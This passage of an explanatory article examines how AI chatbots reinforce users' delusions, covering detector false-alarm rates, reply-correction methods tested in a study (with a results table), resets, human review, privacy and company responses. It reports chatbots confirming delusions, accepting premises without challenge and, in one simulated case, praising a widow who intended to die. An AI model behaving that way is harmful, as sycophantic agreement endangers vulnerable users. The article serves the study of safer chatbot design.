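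Requiring several flags before acting would remove many random errors. It would remove fewer systematic errors, because a novelist who writes dialogue for a mad prophet may trigger the same flag on every page. Interpreting a trend also requires a baseline, such as how the same user wrote a few months earlier.

Screening a smaller group at higher risk would help more. If 1% of a group were affected, about 15% of the flags from a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be correct. People who spend many hours a day discussing one extraordinary idea might be such a group, but nobody has measured how many of them are affected. Even then, most flags could be wrong, just as most of the workshop guests Eileen Barker studied never joined the Unification Church.

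A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth having, depending on the response to it. With about 79 false alarms for each correct flag, a response does more good than harm only if it helps each correctly flagged user more than about 79 times as much as it harms each person flagged by mistake. A reminder to take a break might meet that standard, but suspending an account or phoning a relative almost certainly would not.

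### Correcting the chatbot's course

The mildest response is to change the chatbot's next reply. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier messages were the strongest influence sustaining delusional content, so a correction has to overcome the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with those messages as well as the user's belief.

*Lost in Delusion* compared several ways of doing this in the four weaker models. It left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because they already behaved safely almost all the time. The table shows average results for conversations that included a delusion. Confirmation scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

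| What the model did before replying | Confirmation of the delusion | Replies directing the user to help in the most dangerous phase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.88 | 36% |
| Assessed the user's distress | 0.83 | 38% |
| Assessed whether the user was deluded | 0.66 | 39% |
| Assessed delusion and wrote itself advice on how to reply | 0.60 | 45% |
| Followed a permanent safety instruction | 0.75 | 40% |
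| Summarised the conversation | 0.94 | 28% |

Only assessing the delusion and writing advice together produced a statistically clear reduction in confirmation specific to delusional conversations, but this did not solve the problem. The same method led to help in 58% of replies to users who were distressed but not delusional. It also made the models somewhat more dismissive of users' emotions.

Assessing distress achieved little because a model could detect danger and still fail to act on it. In one simulated conversation that involved no delusion, a widow had stopped taking her blood pressure medication. The model noted that she intended to die, but its reply praised her for letting go.

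The simulated users responded to what the models wrote, so the conversations diverged. A method might look better partly because its early replies led to easier messages later. Simulated users also cannot show whether a real person would have recovered.

The same experiments suggest that companies could flag long runs of chatbot replies that accept the user's premise without questioning it. In delusional conversations, longer runs went with fewer attempts to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations without a delusion, the relationship was weaker and went the other way (0.26). Comforting the user showed no such difference between the two kinds of conversation. An early-warning system could therefore count unchallenged claims and ignore sympathy, although this result also needs testing on real chats.

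### When contradiction makes things worse

Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, citing work on psychotherapy that advises against reflexively denying it. Clinicians aim instead for what *Lost in Delusion* calls non-collusive empathy, which means taking the person's distress seriously without agreeing with the delusion, and turning the conversation towards safety and other sources of support.

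Two of the simulated conversations show the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 told a man who thought it was sentient that his reliance on it was a warning sign and that it had only matched patterns. He replied that no machine would have described his burnout with such care, and took the correction as evidence that the chatbot was becoming aware. In the other conversation, a woman who was hurting herself wanted GPT-5.5 to understand her. It wrote that it could understand her pain "without agreeing that you should keep hurting yourself", and suggested how she might begin a message to a crisis line. The first exchange shows how someone could treat a contradiction as support for a belief, but not how often this happens, because the researchers had instructed the model playing the man to hold the delusion.

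Contradiction sometimes works, as it did when Brooks turned to Gemini, but he had already begun to doubt. A flat denial may be more useful to someone who has sought a second opinion than to someone who is still certain. If so, a chatbot might do better to help a convinced user design a fair test of the claim, and to say in advance what result would count against it. None of the experiments described here tested this approach on people.

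### Starting again with a fresh context

Starting a new conversation removes the chatbot's earlier replies from the text it continues. This should help, since a chatbot can behave worse when it stays consistent with its own replies and when a conversation gets long. It would also interrupt the relationship, a little like separating a secondary from a primary in folie à deux, though the user's belief could survive, as it can after separation.

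In *Lost in Delusion*, models that summarised the conversation before replying directed users to help less often, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. A product that starts a new chat but loads a summary of the old one could therefore undo much of the benefit of starting over. Some users would undo it themselves, like the one who kept pasting in a text to restore the chatbot's personality.

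A sudden reset could also be dangerous. Moore and colleagues thought that users' fear of losing "their" chatbot contributed to some delusions about AI companies. One man believed that a company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. Someone with that belief could see a reset as another killing. It may be safer to make the chatbot gradually less intimate, or to explain a reset before it happens, but both ideas need testing.

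### Encouraging outside contact

Outside contact addresses the pattern that the older literature supports most strongly. The members of the Human Line Project who spoke to NPR consider it central to recovery. The group has around 200 members, who talk in text channels and weekly calls. James, who had tried to free ChatGPT from its maker, said other members offered him disagreement and replies that weren't instant. These accounts come from people who found the group helpful enough to stay, so they don't show how well it works for others.

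James began to recover when he read about Brooks in The New York Times. He still believed that he was rescuing a sentient being, but within a few paragraphs he recognised his own experience, although nobody had contradicted him directly. He sent the article to his friends, who had known he was excited about an AI project but not how deeply he was involved. A chatbot could offer a similar account to a user whose conversation was following the same course. This would take little effort and do little harm if the flag was wrong, so it is a good candidate for a trial.

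Telling a user to contact someone is often not enough. Moore and colleagues saw many of the harmed users return to the chatbot in crisis repeatedly, and they doubt that giving out a crisis line number works for everyone. The people around a user may also have stopped listening, or may be part of the delusion. A contact the user chose while well would avoid some of these problems, and the user would have agreed to the call in advance.

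### Human review

Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis workers could read flagged chats and join them. A trained person could notice that a "prophecy" belongs to a novel, or ask the user about sleep, medication and family.

The number of chats makes review difficult. With 800 million weekly users, the detector with 95% specificity would flag about 40 million people a week. If each reviewer could assess 200 people a week, the company would need more than 200,000 reviewers, or about 6,500 at 99.9% specificity. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search.

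A second automated check could shorten the queue, but only if its errors differed from those of the first. If it had 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity among the 50,595 people flagged per million, it would keep 567 who were affected and about 500 who were not, so just over half of the remaining flags would be correct. It would also miss another 63 people who needed help. If both checks misclassified fiction as belief, however, the novelists would stay in the queue.

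### What screening costs in privacy

A woman who did this work, whom the Pulitzer Center calls Sarah, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. With automated screening, people read fewer of the messages, but the software still has to examine everyone's. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a company would scan the chats of more than 1,400 people for each one who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

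Mehta and colleagues warn that labelling users could stigmatise them, lead to unsuitable interventions or account restrictions, and put an unequal burden on groups poorly represented in the researchers' examples. They also worry that a company could misuse a system that finds vulnerable people to keep those people talking. They want any system built on their work to include human review and a way for users to contest a decision. People who fear being reported might also stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, which would remove a chance to direct them to help.

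Some designs would expose less about users. Mehta and colleagues' method for measuring influence needs only a yes-or-no label for each message, so an analyst could look for escalation without seeing the text, although a program must still read the messages to label them. Flags on the chatbot's conduct can trigger a better reply without creating a record about the user. Users could also run a tool that labels the patterns in their own exported chats, alone or with a relative. This would avoid surveillance, but it would mostly reach people who already had doubts.

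### What companies have done

OpenAI has relied mainly on changing how its chatbot responds. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company said in September 2025 that it was beginning to route conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which take longer to reply. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently, and it also planned to let people add trusted contacts. Routing is suitable when a flag is uncertain, because a person flagged by mistake only gets a different model. The benefit may be modest, since extra reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.4 in *DelusionEval*.

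OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that its updated model failed to respond as intended 65% to 80% less often across a range of mental health topics. The Star reports a smaller improvement from expert evaluations, in which GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. Both results measure the quality of replies, not how many users recovered or how often the system mistook a healthy person for an ill one.

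Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI announced it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. This restriction requires the company to judge users' ages but not their mental health. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told NPR they were working with mental health experts to improve their chatbots' responses. Moore and colleagues want companies to publish the results of their safety experiments, even unfavorable ones, which would let outsiders see how often the flags are wrong.
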